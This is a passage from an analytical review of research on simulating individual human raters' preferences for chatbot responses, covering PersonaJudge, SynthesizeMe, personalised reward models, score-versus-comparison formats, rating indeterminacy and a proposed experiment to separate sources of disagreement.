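On harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example and an advantage of about 4 points with four or eight, as you'd expect if the model was gradually learning about the rater. On helpfulness, the advantage was already 4 points with one example and hardly grew. Part of the helpfulness advantage may come from two raters who almost never chose neutral. The researchers skipped the first step for them and always predicted a preference, which gave PersonaJudge correct information about these raters that it hadn't learned from the examples.

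Another test concerns the judgments in which a rater disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the pair. Among pairs on which at least two raters agreed, these made up 20.2% of judgments on harmlessness and 23.3% on helpfulness. PersonaJudge gave the dissenting rater's answer in 36.7% of these cases on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. A simulator that always predicted the majority would get none of them right, but 36% is only slightly more than the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random.

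PersonaJudge also differed from the majority more often when the rater did, by 12 points on harmlessness and 15 on helpfulness. This could happen without any information about the rater, because a rater can disagree with the majority only on pairs that divide people, and any model is more likely to miss the majority answer on those pairs.

We can also use the dissent rates to compare PersonaJudge with human raters. If 20.2% of harmlessness judgments were dissents, and each split pair had one dissenter among three raters, then about 61% of the pairs were split. Two raters always agree on a unanimous pair and agree a third of the time on a split one, so they agreed on about 60% of harmlessness pairs. The same calculation gives 53% for helpfulness. PersonaJudge was right on 49% of the same harmlessness pairs and 53% of the helpfulness pairs. On harmlessness, then, another person's answer to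 the same question predicted a rater's answer better than PersonaJudge did from a few of that rater's earlier answers.

### Why a constant guess does as well

Always guessing each person's most common answer would be right about 50% of the time on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness. PersonaJudge averaged 2 points lower on harmlessness and 4 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.

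This comparison uses the average of all 64 set-ups, including those in which interface logs made the predictions worse. The best set-up beat the constant guess by 8 or 9 points on each task. He and colleagues do not report whether that difference is significant, and picking the best set-up after seeing the results inflates the difference.

The constant guess does well because people often choose neutral and language models rarely do. Raters chose neutral in 43.9% of harmlessness judgments and 31.1% of helpfulness judgments. The plain judges chose it in at most 4% of judgments on either task. PersonaJudge raised this to between 10% and 20%.

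The design of the prompt may be partly responsible. Its first step divided the examples as evenly as possible between neutral choices and preferences, whatever the rater's habits. Someone who chose neutral 80% of the time and someone who chose it 20% of the time would both appear to choose it about half the time. The prompt therefore didn't show how often each rater chose neutral, which the constant guess relies on. A simulator that combined the examples with a count of each person's past answers might beat both this simulator and the constant guess.

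The results for individual raters suggest that much of the gain on harmlessness came from a few people. Averaged over the four language models, the plain judge was right about one rater only 12% of the time. Since it almost never predicted neutral, this person must have chosen neutral on most pairs. PersonaJudge raised accuracy for this rater to 53%. Two others gained 23 and 18 points. Accuracy for the remaining 18 raters fell by about a point on average. The examples made predictions worse for 11 of the 21 raters on harmlessness and 10 of 21 on helpfulness, although the best set-up may have done so for fewer.

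### Who is hard to simulate?

Average accuracy ranged from 0.375 to 0.565 across harmlessness raters and from 0.386 to 0.655 across helpfulness raters. On helpfulness, the people who chose neutral most often were the hardest to predict. The correlation between a rater's share of neutral answers and PersonaJudge's accuracy was −0.89. The model correctly predicted only 24% of neutral helpfulness judgments, which lowered its accuracy on people who made many of them.

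The correlation was only −0.27 on harmlessness. The model correctly predicted more of the neutral judgments there (36%), and its predictions improved most for some of the people who probably chose neutral most often.

Raters who often disagreed with the other two raters were harder to simulate. The correlation between how often a rater disagreed and how accurately the models predicted that rater's answers was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. Much of this association remained after accounting for neutral answers. The language models can already predict what most people prefer fairly well, and a handful of examples doesn't change their predictions much.

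Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who chose neutral more often in one also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation for PersonaJudge's accuracy was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten people. So someone may often choose neutral in both tasks but be hard to predict in only one.

He and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice. Some of the people who seem hard to simulate may be inconsistent, in which case no simulator could do much better on them. Others may have stable but unusual tastes that the model failed to learn. More examples would improve predictions only for this second group.

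### Descriptions drawn from past choices

SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues propose, turns a person's past choices into a written description. It works as follows:

1. A language model sees pairs of answers that the person has compared. It guesses which answer the person preferred and explains why.
2. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats the process on ten random selections of the person's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some of the person's other choices.
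3. A language model uses these explanations to write a persona, a short description of what the person seems to like.
4. With the persona as background, the method selects the past choices that are most useful as examples.

An AI judge then uses the persona and the examples to predict a new choice. The second step is meant to remove wrong explanations of a choice by testing them on the person's other choices.

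To test the method, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from the choices of 131 users of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) and 723 PRISM participants. The typical Arena user had compared only seven pairs of answers, about five of which were available for learning. The typical PRISM participant had 22 pairs.

The benchmark is harder than an ordinary sample of chats. The researchers kept only requests where reasonable people might disagree about the answer, then removed pairs on which five AI judges all agreed. Both steps lower every simulator's score. They also leave more room for personalisation to help, so its gains would probably be smaller on everyday requests.

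These are the results with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Simulator | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI judge | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with notes on the user from earlier chats | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Judge with persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with selected examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward model, not personalised | 71.5% | 63.5% |
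| Reward model with persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 4.4 points on Arena is the full method's improvement over the judge that had notes on the user. Its improvement over the plain judge is 5.3 points on Arena and 2.6 on PRISM. The examples seem to account for all of this improvement, at least in this model, because the persona alone did no better than the plain judge and adding it to the examples didn't help.

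The personas contain some accurate information. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. Another language model judged that a persona strongly matched its own user's statement 56% of the time, compared with 46% or 47% for a random user's statement. The difference of about 10 points suggests that most of a persona is either generic or something the user didn't mention.

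An unpersonalised reward model trained on tens of thousands of other people's choices in the same two datasets was much more accurate than every personalised judge. For these users, knowing what people on the site tend to like helped prediction much more than knowing a few of the individual's own choices. Adding personas to the reward model raised its accuracy by less than a point, well within the margin of error.

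More data per person would probably help. On Arena, the personalised judge's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each extra choice it could learn from, up to 15. Such gains usually level off, as they did in PersonaJudge after four examples, so another 15 choices would probably add less than the 12 points this rate implies.

Results with other language models were mixed. SynthesizeMe improved predictions on PRISM for all seven other models that Ryan and colleagues tried, by between 0.5 and 2.8 points. On Arena, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 68.1% to 66.4%. The researchers suggest that Gemini's developers may have trained it on the public Arena data, which would make it unusually accurate there without SynthesizeMe.

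### A separate weight for one quality

Movva and colleagues personalise predictions by estimating how much each rater cares about a specific quality of a response. To get a list of qualities, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data into simpler features. It found 32 recurring ways in which the two responses in a pair differ, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model then described each one in words, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request".

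To find out which features divide people, they gave each rater a separate weight for one feature at a time:

log-odds of preferring A = α + β_rater × z + γ × (difference in length)

Here z is how much more of the feature response A has than response B, α is a constant, and γ is the weight all raters give to length. In the model, the individual weights, β_rater, follow a bell curve. The curve's average shows what people prefer overall, and its standard deviation shows how much they differ.

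In Community Alignment, the most divisive feature by far was whether a response used prose or a list. The average weight on prose was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation across raters was 0.42, and the researchers estimate that 18% of raters preferred prose. The next most divisive features had a standard deviation of about 0.22, and some features hardly divided people.

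Movva and colleagues then tested whether adjusting this one weight for each person could improve predictions. They estimated shared weights from people who had rated few conversations. For each remaining person, they adjusted the weight on prose using up to 16 of that person's conversations, then tested the result on the rest of that person's choices. This raised AUROC by up to 1.1%.

The gain is statistically reliable but small. On this dataset, a model with shared weights on all the features had an AUROC of 0.687, and an ordinary reward model that read the responses directly had 0.769. A better general model again improves prediction more than this degree of personalisation does.

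One would expect only a small gain from adjusting a single weight when four in five people prefer lists anyway. The researchers deliberately limited the adjustment to format. Adjusting political features as well might predict choices better, but a chatbot trained on those predictions could end up telling people what they already believe.

The model learned people's preferences from fewer conversations when the researchers picked ones in which the responses differed most in their use of lists.

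### Other personalised reward models

Several other methods build information about the user into the reward model itself. Group Preference Optimization predicts a person's new choices from a numerical form of their past ones. Variational Preference Learning compresses those past choices into a short list of numbers that describes the person. PAL treats each person as a mixture of a few typical users. Ryan and colleagues tested all three on PersonalRewardBench, where they scored 54% to 61% on Arena and 54% to 58% on PRISM. The unpersonalised reward models scored 68% to 71% on Arena and 62% to 64% on PRISM, but they had more training data, because they could also be trained on data from users with too few choices for personalisation.

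*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared personalised reward models on one dataset of human choices and two of synthetic ones. The human data came from the five people who had rated the most summaries of Reddit posts in OpenAI's summarisation project. On these ratings, nearly all the methods did about as well as a shared reward model, though a language model that looked up the rater's most similar past choices did much worse. Each of the five people agreed with the majority vote on 81% to 87% of pairs, so there was little to personalise.

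The large gains came from the synthetic data. In one dataset, the imaginary users had opposed preferences, such as for simple or expert explanations, and at least one user disagreed with the others on every pair. In the other, eight reward models served as the users. Synthetic users are also perfectly consistent, so a simulator could in principle predict them with 100% accuracy. Success on such data shows that a method can learn individual preferences when they are strong and stable, but it doesn't show that real people have such preferences.

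Training reward models to match individual users in the synthetic data also made them worse at recognising safe and correctly reasoned answers, with scores on a standard benchmark falling by up to 20%. Models trained on the human ratings changed little and showed no such decline.

A more recent model, P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), infers a persona from the user's history, writes its own scoring criteria for the current request and scores the responses against them. The same person may want short answers while driving and longer ones at home, and the criteria can change to match. P-GenRM improved on earlier methods by an average of 2.31% on personalised reward benchmarks. Repeating the scoring several times and adding scores based on the histories of similar users brought another 3%.

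### Are individuals harder to predict on response ratings?

None of these studies measured individual prediction in the same way for both content labels and response ratings, so the size of any gap is unknown. Orlikowski and colleagues found that rater IDs clearly improved prediction on all five content labels. For response ratings, most gains from personal information were a few points or less. Several differences between the studies could produce that pattern even if people were equally predictable on both.

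The studies differ most obviously in the amount of data. The content-label model trained on about 30 labels per rater for most tasks and 244 for chatbot safety. PersonaJudge used at most eight examples in each step, and SynthesizeMe had about five choices from a typical Arena user. Orlikowski and colleagues also trained the model's parameters, whereas PersonaJudge and the SynthesizeMe judge only received information in a prompt.

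The type of answer also differed. Four of the five content labels used a five-point scale, where a model can improve its predictions just by learning how severely a person rates. The PEBS results showed that this severity has no effect on a choice between two responses.

The summarisation ratings are some evidence that more data isn't enough, because reward models given many choices from each rater still gained almost nothing. But those five raters mostly agreed with one another. A better test would use raters who each compare hundreds of chatbot answers, often disagree with one another and repeat some of the comparisons.

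## Is the gap due to the kind of label or to how the data are collected?

Some of the gap probably comes from how researchers collect response ratings, but nobody has measured how much. The best-supported cause is that the two responses in a pair are often close in quality, which makes people disagree whatever they are asked. Forcing raters to pick one answer when they would accept either also adds randomness, but this happens with content labels too. Asking for comparisons instead of scores, or giving raters longer instructions, seems to change agreement little.

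A typical hate speech dataset mixes harmless posts with vile ones, defines hate speech and asks about one post at a time. A typical dataset of response ratings pairs two competent answers, leaves "better" partly undefined and sometimes forbids ties. If raters instead had to say which of two mildly rude posts was more hateful, without a definition, and choose between a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and gibberish, hate speech would look hard to predict and response ratings easy.

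Small panels of raters add noise to both kinds of data. Panel size alone can't explain much of the gap, since most of the datasets of both kinds have three to five raters per item. But the noise has a larger effect when most items are close calls.

### Scores and comparisons

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data in two formats. In one format, the students scored each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, at a separate time, they saw both responses together and either chose neither or marked one as a little or much better. The same two students judged each pair in both formats.

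If severity caused most disagreements, the students should have agreed more on comparisons, where severity cancels out. They did not. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. The researchers also worked out which response each student's scores favoured, which allows a closer match between the formats:

| Verdicts compared | Same verdict | Opposite preferences | Weighted kappa |
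|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, direct comparison | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two people, preference implied by scores | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| One person, both formats | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

Changing the format altered a student's exact verdict about as often as asking a different student did, but it reversed the preference less often. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. But no student repeated a judgment in the same format, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. In the memory study described earlier, people made the same choice 68% of the time when the format stayed the same. That study used different responses, but its result suggests that many of the students' verdicts would have changed even in the same format.

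Severe disagreements also fell on mostly different pairs in the two formats, with an overlap of about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the difficulty of a judgment depends more on the experiment's design than on the item. Two raters per pair are too few to support this. If the same 40% of pairs were contested in both formats, and the two raters disagreed severely on a separate random quarter of them in each format, severe disagreements would affect 10% of pairs in each, close to the 10% and 13% in the study. The overlap would then be about a quarter even though the format made no difference.

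An older study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found a larger conflict between scores and direct comparisons. It collected both for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. The preference implied by the scores matched the direct comparison only 40.6% of the time. In most of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats favoured opposite responses in 14.2% of all pairs.

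Different people worked on each format, so the mismatches also include disagreement between raters. When Bansal and colleagues compared raters within a format, they gave half credit if only one of two verdicts was a tie. By that rule, the two formats matched 63% of the time, about as often as one rater matched the majority of three others on direct comparisons (62.7%). The format may still have had some effect, because each format's verdict combined several people's judgments, which should have made the formats match more often than that. But the effect was probably much smaller than the 40.6% suggests.

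The format can still change how good a simulator looks. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people compared the picks with another model's responses, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively.

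HelpSteer2-Preference reports a different result for reward models trained on scores and comparisons of the same responses. Wang and colleagues found that the best model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0% on RewardBench and the best one trained only on comparisons got 92.7%. Accuracy with comparisons fell to 91.5% when the training data left out how strongly raters preferred a response. But RewardBench's creators decided the right answers in advance, so these figures can't show which format makes people's own choices easier to predict.

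### What instructions can settle

Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately gave vague instructions. They asked students to judge the "quality" of a response and let them interpret the word, although a one-hour training session included examples.

HelpSteer2-Preference's guidelines are much more specific. Raters had to put following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They also had to search the internet when unsure of a fact, call one response "much better" if it was correct and the other wasn't, and prefer the shorter one if the two were otherwise tied. Yet agreement on the raw comparisons, measured by kappa, was 0.489, only slightly above the students' 0.43. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the raters, responses and scales all differed. Still, if vague instructions were the main cause of disagreement, the difference would probably be larger.

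The guidelines would not determine which answer to the question about the gold and silver necklaces is better. Both answers address the request and neither is wrong, so raters would compare formatting next, and they could reasonably disagree about whether the question needs a numbered list. Unnecessary detail counts against a response, but only under clarity, the last criterion.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes vague tasks from ambiguous ones. A task is vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype", and ambiguous if it doesn't give enough context to infer what the speaker meant. Better guidelines can make "helpful" or "hateful" less vague, but they can't show a rater what an absent user wanted from a chatbot. This may be a lasting reason why response ratings are harder to predict, though content labels sometimes have the same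 problem, as when a rater must judge whether an absent writer meant a slur as a joke or an attack.

Raters' written reasons could help to show which problem matters more. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify one reason per pair, always from a rater who agreed with the overall preference. Raters discussed correctness or completeness in about 61% of these reasons, coherence or clarity in 30%, and length in 24%. These figures show why raters preferred the winning response, which may differ from why others disagreed, so they may not conflict with the earlier finding that length causes more splits than errors do. The full release contains about 24,700 reasons, so someone could compare those of raters who chose differently on the same pair.

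### Picking one answer when both are acceptable

A rater who has to choose between two answers may find both reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls the answers a rater finds reasonable the rater's response set. For a yes-or-no question, this set can be "yes", "no" or both, but a forced choice can't record "both".

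Suppose people have to say whether a chatbot's response is toxic. The share who choose "toxic" is:

share who accept only "toxic" + (share who accept both × chance that they pick "toxic")

The table shows two imaginary responses. Raters who accept both answers pick "toxic" one time in five, perhaps because they are reluctant to accuse.

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Choose "toxic" when forced | Find "toxic" acceptable |
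|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Response Q | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The forced choices look the same for P and Q, with a majority choosing "not toxic" for both. Suppose AI judge X calls both responses "not toxic", while judge Y calls P toxic and Q not toxic. X matches the majority on both responses and Y on only one, so a standard validation would select X. But a developer who wants to block anything that most people could reasonably call toxic should block P and allow Q, as Y does.

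For P, 70% of people also find "not toxic" acceptable, so Judge X isn't simply wrong about it. Which judge is better depends on how the developer wants to use the labels, and forced choices don't contain the information needed to decide.

Guerdan and colleagues' full model also allows for mistakes. A rater has a stable response set, which they would report if they paid careful attention, but they may report a different one through a lapse. The model then describes how the rater gets from the reported set to a single answer. It assumes that everyone who reports the same set for an item has the same chance of picking each answer. This assumption is questionable if some raters habitually give the benefit of the doubt and others don't, and the model then omits a habit that a simulator of individuals could learn.

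The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

Forcing raters to pick one response also limits how accurately a simulator can predict one person's choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students preferred neither response in 20% of comparisons, and Bansal and colleagues' combined verdicts were ties in 31%. If raters had to choose in those cases and did so at random, a perfect simulator would be wrong about half the time and lose 10 to 15 points of accuracy overall. Allowing ties may not improve current simulators' measured accuracy, though, because language models rarely predict the neutral answers people give.

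HelpSteer2-Preference left out a tie option so that raters couldn't avoid choosing, but some raters still wrote, when explaining their choice, that the two responses were equal. Wang and colleagues argue that forcing a choice reveals finer preferences, because raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness score.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair before averaging them. If raters had no preference and flipped a coin between "slightly better" for one response and for the other, three raters would all agree 25% of the time, at least three of four would agree 62.5% of the time, and at least three of five would always agree. Each pair had three to five raters, so random choices could produce a figure like 45.5%.

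Many content-label datasets also require a yes or no, so forced choice can explain the gap between the two kinds of label only if raters find both answers acceptable more often when judging AI responses than when labeling content. An experiment in the early version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper concerned toxicity, so the problem affects content labels too.

### Nine people who nearly always agreed

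In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people scored 300 AI responses from 0 to 100 and agreed closely. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939. The raters were also similarly strict. The study's measure of absolute agreement, which falls when one rater scores lower than another, implies a reliability of about 0.965 for a single person's scores.

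The responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It answered 100 questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Half of the responses were 77 characters or shorter. Some were probably right and others were plainly wrong or incoherent, and people can easily tell these apart.

A simple calculation shows how much such a range of quality can matter. If raters differ only through independent noise, then:

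correlation between two raters = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance of the noise)

A correlation of 0.967 means that the variance between responses is about 29 times the variance of the noise. Suppose the same nine people answered the same question, with the same amount of noise, about responses whose quality varied only a fifth as much. The variance between responses would fall to 1/25 of its former value, and the correlation would drop to 0.54. If quality varied a tenth as much, the correlation would be 0.23.

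This is why closeness seems the most important of the rival explanations, and real data also fit it. Bansal and colleagues found that scores and comparisons conflicted more often on pairs of similar quality. In the student study, agreement had a kappa of 0.48 for the scores but 0.38 for the preferences implied by them. Closeness could explain this drop, because the scores cover good and bad responses to many requests, while each preference depends on the difference between two responses to the same request. The drop could also arise because subtracting one noisy score from another combines their noise, or because a preference has three possible values instead of five.

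Although the nine people agreed with each other, two small AI judges predicted their average score poorly. The correlation was 0.275 for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and 0.340 for Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Human inconsistency can't be the reason, because the average of the nine people's scores was almost perfectly reliable. Both judges were too generous, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by 10. They did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68, and poorly on writing, with 0.16 and 0.13.

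Larger current models would probably do much better, especially on mathematics, where a judge has to work out whether an answer is right. The result shows that response ratings can have a very high ceiling when the responses vary widely in quality, and that a weak simulator can still fall far short of it.

### Movie ratings and fact-checks

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, October 2025) seems to contradict the idea that matters of taste are harder to simulate. The study tested whether GPT-4o mini could replace one person in a group of raters without changing how much the group agreed. One group of 19 people had rated movies from 1 to 5, and another group of 43 had judged the truth of politicians' statements on a three-level scale.

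The researchers replaced each person's labels in turn with the model's and recalculated alpha. They counted the model as equivalent to a person if the change was significantly smaller than a margin based on the difference between two human groups. As a check, they repeated this with random labels in place of the model's.

| Group | Movies, alpha | Fact-checking, alpha |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
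| GPT-4o mini in place of one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Random labels in place of one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |

The model passed the test on movies but failed it on fact-checking. He, Leng and colleagues conclude that models can replace people more easily for judgments of preference than for judgments that require knowledge.

The numbers don't support such a sharp contrast. On fact-checking, the model changed alpha by only 0.002. It failed because the researchers could not rule out a larger change, not because they found one. Their margin was unstable, averaging 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 across repetitions, so it must sometimes have been close to zero. Passing requires two p-values below 0.05, and the larger one was 0.155 for the model and 0.092 for random labels, so random labels came closer to passing.

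The test can hardly detect a bad rater in a large group. One person is in about a tenth of all pairs among 19 raters and a twentieth among 43, so replacing that person can't change alpha much. The people also agreed so little with one another that a substitute could fit in by agreeing with them only weakly. The study does not measure how accurately the model predicted anyone's rating.

The prompt gave the model a list of movies and asked it to rate them as an average movie watcher. The model could also draw on reviews and discussions of those movies from its training data, whereas none exist for a newly written chatbot answer. The result suggests that taste can be easier to imitate when the training data includes people's opinions of the item, but it provides little evidence about response ratings.

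### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would have the same people compare pairs of chatbot responses and pairs of social media posts. For each pair, they would say which text has more of some property, such as hostility, and which is better for a stated purpose. If only the source of the text mattered, answers to both questions would be harder to predict for chatbot responses than for posts. If the kind of judgment mattered, it would be harder to predict which text people call better than which they say has more of the property, for both kinds of text.

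The researchers would need to match the pairs for closeness. A separate panel of perhaps 20 people could judge a large pool of pairs, and the researchers would choose the same mix of lopsided and even splits for each question. New raters would then judge the chosen pairs, because reusing the panel's answers would be misleading when some splits in a small panel are even only by chance. The researchers should also keep a random sample of unmatched pairs, because matching would hide a real source of difficulty if pairs of chatbot responses are close more often than pairs of posts.

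Raters could first choose "A", "B" or "either", and those who chose "either" would then have to pick one. This would record both their response sets and their forced choices, and show how often raters are indifferent on each question.

The researchers would have to show raters some of the same pairs again after a few weeks, in the same format. To measure a match rate near 70% to within 3 points, they would need about 900 repeated judgments for each question, and more if people differ greatly in consistency. Two answers per pair would still leave a wide range for the ceiling on prediction accuracy, and a third wouldn't narrow it. For example, a rater who makes their usual choice 80% of the time on every pair would give three matching answers on 52% of pairs. So would a rater who always repeats their choice on 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, but the ceiling is 80% for the first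 rater and 68% for the second. Four answers per pair could distinguish the two raters, because the first would split two to two on 15% of pairs and the second on 24%.

One simulator would then predict every rater's answers, with the same number of that person's earlier choices to learn from on each question. The fairest score would be the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

(accuracy − accuracy of a constant guess) / (ceiling − accuracy of a constant guess)

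| Imaginary result | Constant guess | Simulator | Ceiling | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which text is more hostile? | 60% | 78% | 90% | 60% |
| Which text is better? | 50% | 65% | 75% | 60% |

Here the simulator is 13 points less accurate on the second question but has learned the same share of what can be learned. If real results looked like this, response ratings would be harder to predict only because people are less consistent about them and a constant guess does worse. If the simulator learned a smaller share on the second question even for matched pairs, people would have stable preferences that it had failed to learn. The researchers could then give it more of each person's choices and see whether the difference shrank.
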